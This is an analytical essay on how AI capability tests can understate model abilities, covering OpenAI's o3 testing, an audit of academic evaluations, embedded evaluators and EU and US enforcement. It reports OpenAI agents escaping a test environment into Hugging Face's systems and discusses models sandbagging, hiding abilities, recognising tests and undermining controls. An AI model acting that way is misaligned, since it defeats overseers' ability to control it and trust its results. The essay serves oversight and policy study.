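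Comparing six months for GPT-4 with a few days for o3 may exaggerate how much testing time has shrunk. The six months seem to cover all of GPT-4's testing, while the few days are what particular testers had for o3. A single team could still be short of time during those six months, as METR was when it tested an early version of GPT-4. It would be fairer to compare the hours each team spent on each model.

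The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had limited its most demanding tests to older, less capable models. The company had committed to testing whether its models could help with misuse such as making biological weapons. Such testing can require custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts. But in the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, OpenAI said only that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, and gave no such result for newer models.

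OpenAI could have used GPT-4o's improvement from fine-tuning as a safety margin for o3-mini, but only a rough one, because fine-tuning might have improved one model much more than the other. OpenAI had trained o3-mini to reason at length before answering and hadn't done this with GPT-4o.

A third complaint was about checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Testers sometimes received one while OpenAI was still developing the model. A former technical employee called this bad practice. If later training adds an ability, testing the checkpoint won't reveal it, however carefully the testers work.

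OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that there was no agreed standard for when to fine-tune a model in testing, and that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

The reply about automation is only partly convincing, because although software can run a thousand tasks overnight, someone still has to read the failures and adapt the prompts and tools to the new model.

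OpenAI's answer about checkpoints is stronger, at least for o3. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). How much this helped depends on how the assessors divided their time. For example, a team that spent four days on a checkpoint and one on the final version could have used the last day to check that its earlier results still held, but would have had little chance to discover anything new.

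OpenAI was also able to do more when it chose to, as it did later in 2025 with its worst-case test of gpt-oss.

### A short test and an understated score

These reports are good evidence that some testers were rushed, but they aren't evidence that o3 was more capable than its scores suggested, because they describe how much time testers had and not what they missed.

To prove that a score was too low, someone has to get a higher one from the same model on the same tasks. OpenAI could give an archived copy of o3 to a new team for a month, the length of METR's 2024 protocol. If the original team got 35% and the new team gets 55%, the first score was far too low, whereas a new score of 37% would mean the original team's few days were enough for that test.

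The new team would need to use only methods that existed in April 2025. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of rushed testing with the effect of newer methods. Suppose the score rises from 35% to 45% with the old methods, then to 60% with scaffolds invented later. The original testers missed the first 10 percentage points because they were rushed. They couldn't have found the other 15 even with more time, although a good safety margin should have allowed for them.

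An understated score matters only if a more accurate one could have changed a decision. If the threshold for the release decision is 50%, an increase from 5% to 10% makes no difference, but an increase from 35% to 55% does.

Records from the original test could settle some of this without a new one. The most useful would be:

- the date each team received each version of the model, and what changed between that version and the released one;
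- whether the version still refused requests, and whether anyone fine-tuned it on the dangerous task;
- the number of attempts at each task, the budget for each attempt, and how many failures ended at the limit;
- the best score at the end of each day;
- any extra time or access the testers requested and didn't get.

Daily scores are especially useful for judging whether a deadline cut testing short. Suppose one team's best scores over four days are 20%, 34%, 35% and 35%, while another's are 20%, 28%, 35% and 41%. Both had the same short deadline, but only the second was clearly still improving when time ran out. The first team's plateau is harder to interpret, so its other records would still be needed.

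The checkpoint complaint is easier to resolve. OpenAI could run the same automated tests on the checkpoint and the released model. If the two score nearly the same on a wide range of tasks, the checkpoint was probably a fair substitute.

### What developers publish

Developers usually describe their tests in a system card, a report they publish with a new model. To compare the effort behind two system cards, a reader needs to know whether each developer removed refusals, whether it fine-tuned the model, and how many attempts, how much computation and how many days its testers had. Without those details, the reader can't tell whether a company's low score reflects a weaker model or less effort by its testers.

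Two companies can both say they fine-tuned a model but have used different methods. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss was very different from Anthropic's training of Claude 3 on an earlier Claude's demonstrations, but the two tests would look equivalent in a table that recorded only "fine-tuned: yes."

Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes how the main developers organise their testing. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review, while Google DeepMind combines them with specialist teams who try to get past a model's safeguards by hand. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies.

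Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in the real world. A model may refuse a dangerous request at first, then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context. Single-prompt tests are cheap to run and easy to grade, but they can make a model's safeguards look better than they are. Overstating safeguards is a different error from understating ability, but evaluators can make both because long conversations take more work to test.

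OpenAI, which had faced accusations of rushing a year earlier, led the risk assessment category in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. This suggests some progress, but a company can run many different tests and put little elicitation into each, so the grade doesn't show whether testers had enough time.

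Public disclosure may be getting worse. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades what developers publish about their models, has fallen from 58 to 40 over its past two releases, according to the 2026 AI Index.

### The audit of academic papers

Academic researchers also test AI models, but readers of their papers often can't tell how much elicitation they did. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched for papers about language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 met its criteria. The papers covered medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning.

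The audit checks for three problems. Researchers may have tested a model that was already old. They may have used a cheaper version when the same company offered a better one, such as GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o. Or they may not have reported the settings, so readers can't tell whether the model had tools or could reason before it answered.

Gringras and Salahshoor measured the first two with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, with GPT-5 set at 150. They compared the model tested in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time.

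| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median gap to the best available model (12,668 papers) | 10.45 points |
| Growth in the gap | 4.07 points a year |
| Median gap where the paper states its test date (746 papers) | 3.52 points |
| Full-text papers that state when the test took place | 18.4% |
| Abstracts that draw conclusions about "AI" in general | 52.5% |
| Full-text papers on reasoning models that disclose whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
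| Abstracts on reasoning models that disclose this | 2.2% |

A gap of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But the gap was about a third as large in the papers that stated when they ran their tests. For most of the others, Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. If they guessed too late, they compared the tested model with a newer competitor than the researchers could have used, which made the gap look bigger. Researchers who report their dates may also choose models more carefully. The evidence that papers tend to test models behind the frontier is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap.

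Nearly four out of five full papers on reasoning models don't state whether reasoning was turned on, although this setting can change the result a great deal. Gringras and Salahshoor give an invented example of what may follow. A medical study tests GPT-4o-mini with no tools, web search or worked examples, and concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and doctors or officials start to repeat it.

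They also illustrate how several modest shortfalls could add up. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, 39% of the performance is left. With numbers from published comparisons, they get about 12%. That figure shouldn't be taken as a measurement, because four of the comparisons also change the model, so what looks like the effect of a poor scaffold is partly the effect of an older model. The settings also aren't independent, because extra computation can make up for some of what a weak scaffold loses.

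Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies with a better model or more elicitation, and they say a finding isn't wrong just because the model tested was far from the frontier. A newer model might fail the same medical test. Their audit shows that many tests were weak or poorly described but, like the reports about OpenAI, it doesn't prove that any particular score was too low.

They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such tests, and suggest that journals enforce it and that funders pay for access to better models. The checklist would help readers spot a test that didn't draw out a model's full abilities. It would improve the tests themselves only if having to report "reasoning off, no tools" led researchers to turn reasoning and tools on.

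### The case for evaluators inside the company

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. This lets them find out what customers will get, but they start late and see little of how the developer uses the model.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, thinks this is no longer enough. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. First, some of the worst dangers may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Third, models may recognise that they are being tested.

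In Apollo's main example, from July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The investigation that followed also shows how little time outsiders could get. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit first had two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for a total of six. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key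 details. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

This was an inquiry into an incident, not a test of dangerous capabilities, but the investigators named a specific weakness in their own work and explained the cause. The inquiry is therefore better evidence of a rushed evaluation than a complaint about a short deadline would be.

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Later that month, GovAI recommended that such assessments be continuous, with a detailed report at least every three months.

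An evaluator inside the company, unlike one outside, could run the developer's own scaffold, look at training records and ask engineers what works. It could also read trade secrets and publish only a conclusion, which Apollo Research thinks could make a developer's claims more credible without revealing sensitive information. Apollo accepts that developers understand their own training runs far better than an outsider could, but thinks outside groups can specialise and then use what they learn at several companies.

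### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and model versions from different stages of development.

| Organisation | Task | Main limit |
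|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff that Apollo may talk to |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had no agreed scope at the announcement |
| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
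| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team in the announcements, six people who will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is about 520 person-days if they all work full time, nearly 30 times as many as the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident had on site (at most 18).

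Apollo will have more time, but its access will be limited. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) explains that Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. The company can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can also limit what supporting evidence Apollo publishes, though Apollo may explain to readers how these restrictions affected its work.

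Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Its staff were due to start in early December and stay for six weeks, with access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning. OpenAI provides the computation and equipment but doesn't pay Transluce. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If the other assessors reported this too, readers could start to tell whether an evaluator chose not to investigate a question or couldn't because OpenAI refused access.

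### Whether this is employee-level access

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Other safety researchers have criticised all four arrangements. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

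Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators in the Hugging Face incident until the company fired him. He believes OpenAI is quietly retreating from Altman's promise. According to thezvi, two other safety researchers whom OpenAI fired agree. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised much more.

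OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. It also has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally.

The critics are right that this isn't what Altman promised. An employee doesn't need permission for each conversation and doesn't leave after six weeks. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for some restrictions, since its models and code are valuable to thieves and competitors. But once OpenAI has vetted an assessor, security doesn't obviously explain why it should choose which employees the assessor may talk to.

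Talking freely with a developer's staff is especially useful for elicitation. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had to accept OpenAI's statement about elicitation techniques without checking it. An assessor who could talk to any engineer, or search old messages for the name of a benchmark, could check such a statement. An engineer might mention a prompt or a scaffold that nobody thought to include in the official answer.

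### Alignment before capability

The first assessments won't do much to settle how far capability tests understate what models can do, because they will mostly examine what models tend to do and whether anyone would notice, rather than the most they could do. OpenAI says the assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Apollo will look for signs that models work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

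The two overlap when a model hides an ability. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for undermining the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Evidence that models sometimes conceal their aims would make low scores on dangerous tasks harder to trust. Finding no such evidence would make sandbagging somewhat less likely, but a model may still score too low because of a bad scaffold or a small budget.

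A comparable assessment of capability would put evaluators inside the company with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, permission to fine-tune it, and the developer's best scaffold. They could start on early checkpoints, build their tools while training continued, and finish most of the work before the final version arrived. This would ease the problem testers had with o3, because a few days may be enough to rerun a good test but are too few to design one.

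OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, to study how test results influence decisions to release a model. It would still concern alignment tests, but Transluce might get internal records that could show whether OpenAI treats a pass as proof.

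## When a test result can support a legal finding

Suppose a regulator receives a report that a new model scored well below a danger threshold after a few days of testing. The regulator might want to find that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that the developer failed to test it properly. Each finding needs different proof, so evidence that supports one may be useless for another.

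### What each finding needs as proof

To find that a model has crossed a threshold, a regulator needs to show genuine successes on tasks that stand in for the feared harm, but it doesn't need to show that the testing was thorough. The developer can argue that the model had seen the answers in training, that its successes were mostly due to a specialist's scaffold, or that the tasks were much easier than a real attack. It can also dispute what the threshold means, which is much easier when the threshold is "gives significant help to a novice" than when it is "completes half of these 60 tasks."

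A finding that the model has *not* crossed the threshold needs a low score and a good reason to think that no relevant attacker could get a much higher one. The developer has to specify those attackers, show that its testers had at least the same tools and skills, and allow for what the testers may have missed. A regulator can overturn the finding with a single much higher score. The regulator can also weaken the finding without running any tests, such as by showing that the score was still rising when the testing budget ran out.

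A finding of inadequate testing is about what the developer did, so the regulator doesn't need to establish whether the model is dangerous. Similarly, a food inspector can penalise a restaurant for keeping no record of its fridge temperatures without proving that anyone fell ill. The regulator must show that the law required testing to some standard and that the testing on record fell short of it. The developer can reply that the law didn't require the missing work, that a cheaper method was good enough, or that its staff did the work but left it out of the report.

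### What the EU requires of a test

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest testing duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the current threshold.

A developer can try to rebut that presumption under Article 52 of the EU AI Act by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission must reject the argument if the developer can't substantiate it. A low score from a brief test would be poor support, because the developer has to show that the risk is absent.

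The Act gives little detail on how to test. Its main duty, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Article 55*, requires developers to evaluate these models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The article doesn't mention elicitation. The detail is in the Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the institute also reproduces. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, and those that don't use it must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

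| Subject | Binding under the Act | Added by the voluntary Code |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | State-of-the-art evaluation | State-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what likely attackers could do and the tools the model will have in ordinary use |
| Time | No set period | Enough to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days suits most of them |
| Access for testers | No set level | Where appropriate, the model's internals and raw reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
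| Resources | No set level | Enough computation for long runs and repeats, enough staff, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals |
| External evaluators | No duty to use them | Required, with two exceptions |
| Records | Evaluation strategies, results and the method for identifying limitations | How the testers elicited the model, what resources they had, and at least five random samples from each relevant test |

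A developer may skip external evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also skip them if it searched early and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Under the Code's glossary, a list introduced by "including" is a minimum. The passage on computation uses that word, so adequate budgets must at least allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. But the passage on elicitation introduces fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra computation with "such as", which makes them examples, so a developer that didn't fine-tune can argue that it met the standard another way. That argument is weak if the developer publishes the model's weights, because the Code separately requires testers to match likely attackers, who could then fine-tune the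 model themselves.

The 20 business days are also an example rather than a fixed minimum. A team might reasonably need less time to rerun a familiar test and much more to invent a new one.

The Code lets developers run lighter tests during development without meeting the full standard, as long as they complete the full process before putting the model on the market. They may also use a less advanced method in place of the state of the art if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Such a method might be enough for some cyber risks if the model can barely write a working program, but it is hard to see how it could be enough for a model near a threshold.

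Signatories must also add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code lists under-elicitation among the things this margin should cover, but doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could only start enforcing them on August 2, 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

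An investigation can start with fairly little evidence. Under *Article 90*, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk. According to the European Commission, companies that build products on a model can also complain, including about inadequate evaluation.

The Commission can then demand the developer's test records and any other information it needs to check compliance, as set out in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. If the records aren't enough, Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office test the model itself or bring in independent experts. The Office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, even if it doesn't suspect a breach.

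The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) could give these testers far better access than outside evaluators have usually had. The Commission can request the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logging so the developer can't watch what the testers try. The developer must also ensure that technical limits don't hinder a proper evaluation. If the Commission uses these powers fully, it could repeat a weak test with fine-tuning and a much larger budget.

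Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask a developer to add safeguards if the Commission's own evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate. The part of Article 93 on ordinary compliance mentions only Articles 53 and 54, but the duty to evaluate is in Article 55, so the Commission has no equally explicit power to tell a developer to test again.

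Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. The same limit applies to a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information.

Before deciding a case, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, with confidential material removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, though each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of about ten years.

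The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must make an initial finding that the developer has probably broken the law, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

### Whether inadequate testing is the easiest finding to enforce

A finding of inadequate testing is attractive to a regulator because the evidence is mostly in documents that the law or the Code requires the developer to write. Signatories must keep records of their evaluations for at least ten years and be able to show the AI Office how they made their key decisions. A regulator can learn from these records in an afternoon that a team had four days and a single scaffold, whereas proving what the model could have done with a better scaffold might take months.

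Pointing to a low test score would defeat the other two findings, but it doesn't defeat a finding about conduct, because the quality of the test that produced the score is in doubt. It also doesn't help the developer much if the model later turns out to be harmless, except perhaps by reducing the fine.

But someone still has to decide what "state of the art" means. Suppose a developer used METR's general-purpose scaffold instead of its own coding product. The regulator might call this a shortcut, and the developer could answer that METR compared such scaffolds and found no significant difference. Both sides would still bring experts to argue about elicitation, but the dispute would be narrower because the regulator would only have to show that competent testers would have done more.

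The Code is also voluntary, and Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days, so a signatory that gives its testers ten days hasn't automatically broken the law. The Commission would have to argue that the evaluation as a whole fell short of the state of the art, using the Code as strong evidence of what that standard is. Against a developer that never signed, the argument requires one more step. To impose a fine, the Commission would also have to show intent or negligence, which should be easy if staff asked for more time in writing and managers refused.

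A developer could also satisfy a conduct rule on paper without testing well. It could give a mediocre team 20 business days, a large budget and permission to fine-tune, document all of this, and still get a score that is far too low. Regulators can reduce this risk by also looking at what the testers achieved with those resources, such as whether the score had stopped rising and whether the team had investigated its failures. The random samples that signatories must provide would help, because an expert can often tell from a few transcripts that a tool was broken.

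The work also requires staff. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's chapter supported a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that it had nobody whose job was to follow the technical frontier. A regulator without such staff may not recognise an outdated scaffold. Outsiders can do some of the checking from public documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had published with the Code's elicitation standard, including details such as flexible token limits in cyber tests. The comparison was limited to what the companies chose to publish.

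Inadequate testing is probably the easiest finding to enforce when the score is low and the testing fell far short, such as when a model with public weights was not fine-tuned at all. It is much harder to enforce when the developer did competent work and the regulator thinks it should have done more. When a test has produced clear, genuine successes, it is simpler to find that the model crossed the threshold, because the regulator doesn't need to argue about how hard anyone tried.

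### Disclosure laws in California and New York

American state law gives regulators less to enforce. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no standard for elicitation, such as a minimum testing time, a minimum inference budget or a duty to fine-tune.

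Under SB 53, California's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that promised fine-tuning in its framework and didn't do it. A developer that made no such promise couldn't be penalized for skipping fine-tuning, which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to have measured its model's maximum abilities after three days of prompting might violate that rule, though the law protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

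New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to regulating elicitation, because it required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, giving it more computation or combining it with other software. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, which emphasizes published frameworks and incident reports.

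Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could still be useful, but one who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures would approve a bad test as long as the company carried it out as planned.

### Declaring the assumption and defending it

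In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that a developer that relies on test results to show safety should have to list the assumptions behind them and defend each one, with outside experts reviewing the defence. This would make inadequate testing easier to identify. The assumptions include that the testers elicited the model's abilities adequately, that the developer has considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, and that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the corresponding real-world tasks.

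A declaration about elicitation might read: "We assume that no criminal group will get a success rate more than 15 points above ours. Our testers used a version without refusals and ten times the computation that we expect such a group to buy. The score stopped rising at a third of that budget. Criminals can't fine-tune the model, because we don't offer fine-tuning and the weights are secure." A reviewer can challenge every sentence of this, but couldn't if the declaration said only that the model "did not reach the threshold" and left out the assumptions and test conditions.

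A developer that wants to use today's results to clear its *next* model would need to declare more assumptions, for example that warning signs appear long enough before the danger for the next round of tests to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart don't think anyone can rigorously justify that assumption at present.

Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, regulators could halt development if a developer fails to justify its assumptions, even if no test has found anything dangerous. For high-risk systems, they want development to stop unless reviewers judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability. They also say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify assuming full elicitation for models that might cause harm on their own. Applied strictly, the rule could stop work on any model for which such harm is a serious possibility, however much its developer spent on testing.

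Some people would welcome that result. A government that doesn't want to go so far could keep the declarations and require something milder when one fails, such as extra safeguards or a second test by someone else. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests are worth running even when the assumptions can't be justified, but they object to using such tests as proof of safety.

The EU Code already contains much of this. Its signatories must give the AI Office a report that justifies in detail why they consider the risk acceptable, including the safety margin, and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They must also update the report if, for instance, a larger inference budget materially changes what the model can do. But they don't need the AI Office's approval before release. The report is due when the model goes on the market, and a developer acting in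 good faith can get up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version. The model may therefore already have customers by the time anyone at the AI Office reads the justification, whereas under *Declare and Justify* a developer with a bad argument could be stopped from continuing.

### Safeguards without proof

A developer that can't prove its model is below a threshold can treat it as above the threshold. This precautionary designation lets the developer put protections in place without first settling what the model can do.

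Anthropic set a precedent in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer clearly rule out the relevant danger, as it had for earlier models.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 began the same way, with a pause while the company was still unsure, but ended with proof that the model had crossed the threshold. The precautionary stage lasted less than four weeks. During that time, a developer waiting for certainty would have been running a dangerous model under weaker controls. Anthropic's designation covered a public release and didn't depend on resolving the doubt.

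Both companies acted under their own policies, and the Commission would find it harder to impose the same thing. Under Article 93, it can request safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and "we can't rule it out" may not meet that standard. Interim measures look more promising. If a developer has probably infringed Article 55 by testing a model badly, and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the wording seems to allow the Commission to hold the model back while someone tests it properly. The bad testing would be the infringement, but the Commission would still need separate evidence of the urgent risk.

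Safeguards on a harmless model waste money, and most models might be harmless. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 models pass a weak test and 100 of those are dangerous. If a regulator required safeguards on all 900, the rule would cover eight harmless models for every dangerous one. Suppose that safeguards cost $10 million per model and prevent half of the expected harm. The rule would then cost $90 million per dangerous model, so it would be worthwhile if each dangerous model would otherwise cause at least $180 million of expected harm. If only one dangerous model in a hundred ever led to a disaster, that disaster would have to cost at least $18 billion to justify the rule. A bad pandemic would cost far more than that, but many cyberattacks would cost far less.

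The case for a precautionary designation is stronger if developers can get it lifted. METR's 2024 protocol aimed to test a model for about $2 million. A developer facing $10 million in safeguard costs would pay for such a test if a good result would lift the designation, and the regulator would get better evidence. But this works only where an adequate test exists. If the worry is that a model is hiding its abilities, there may be no result that clears it, and a harmless model could stay under restrictions indefinitely. A regulator should therefore say in advance what evidence would end a designation, and set a date to review it.

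The burden of precaution also falls unevenly. A large company may already have filters and security that it can apply to one more model, while a start-up would have to build them. The model may refuse to answer a biologist's legitimate question. The burden is heaviest for developers that publish their weights, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, so effective precaution may mean not publishing at all. Narrow safeguards reduce the burden. A doubt about biological weapons is a reason to restrict only help with dangerous biology.

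### A hypothetical file

Suppose a developer that has signed the EU Code releases a new model in the EU. The developer has set its cyber threshold at a 50% success rate on 60 hard hacking challenges. A team tested the model for six working days, with five attempts at each challenge, and it succeeded in 54 of the 300 attempts, or 18%. Nobody fine-tuned the model. The test report gives no token limit and doesn't show how the success rate changed as the model used more tokens. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers. It concludes that the model is safely below the threshold.

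The file doesn't support a finding that the model has crossed the threshold. The 54 successes, if genuine, prove only that the model can solve the challenges involved.

It doesn't support the developer's conclusion either. That conclusion might be correct, since 32 points is a big gap, four times what METR gained from its own work on GPT-4. But a better scaffold raised the number of Palisade's 85 hacking challenges that GPT-4o solved from 43 to 78, a gain of about 41 points. The file doesn't show which case this one resembles, only that the model scored 18% under conditions that the report partly describes.

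Inadequate testing is the most promising finding, but the three gaps in the testing aren't equally serious. Six days is well short of 20, though the developer may be able to show that it had already built and debugged the test for an earlier model. Omitting the budget is at least a reporting failure, because signatories must explain how they elicited the model. It is also a testing failure if the budget turns out to have been too low. How much the lack of fine-tuning matters depends on who could fine-tune the model. If the developer sells a fine-tuning service, the test didn't match what customers can do. If nobody outside the company can fine-tune the model, the developer has a reasonable defence against the charge that it ignored human attackers, but that defence is weaker if someone might steal the weights or there are signs of sandbagging.

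On this file alone, the Commission would have good grounds to demand the full records, and probably not enough for a fine. What it found next could change the case considerably:

| Added evidence | Has the model crossed the threshold? | Did the developer test adequately? |
|---|---|---|
| Most failed attempts ended at a limit of 1 million tokens | Still unknown, and the 18% now means very little | Probably not |
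| The score was flat between 5 and 50 million tokens, and few failures ended at the limit | Less likely, though the scaffold could still be at fault | The budget was probably adequate |
| Emails show that testers asked for two more weeks and managers refused | Still unknown | Probably not, and the refusal is evidence of negligence |
| A new team spends a month with a better scaffold and fine-tuning, and gets 70% without cheating | Yes, under the developer's own definition, unless the training taught the skill and no attacker could repeat it | Probably not, if the methods already existed |
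| The new team gets 21% | Probably not, as far as human attackers are concerned | The original shortfall remains but seems to have done little harm |
| The developer decides to publish the weights | Still unknown, and the old score no longer covers the relevant attackers | Not for this kind of release |

The condition about existing methods protects the developer from being judged in hindsight. If the new team reached 70% with a scaffold invented three months after the release, the original testers weren't negligent for not using it. The developer would still have to update its report and reconsider its safeguards, because the model is now more dangerous in practice than originally reported.

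California would treat the same file differently. The attorney general would first ask what the developer had promised. If the developer's framework committed it to fine-tune every new model before release, skipping that step would be a violation, whether or not any attacker could have fine-tuned the model. If the framework promised only "appropriate evaluations", six days of prompting might well comply.
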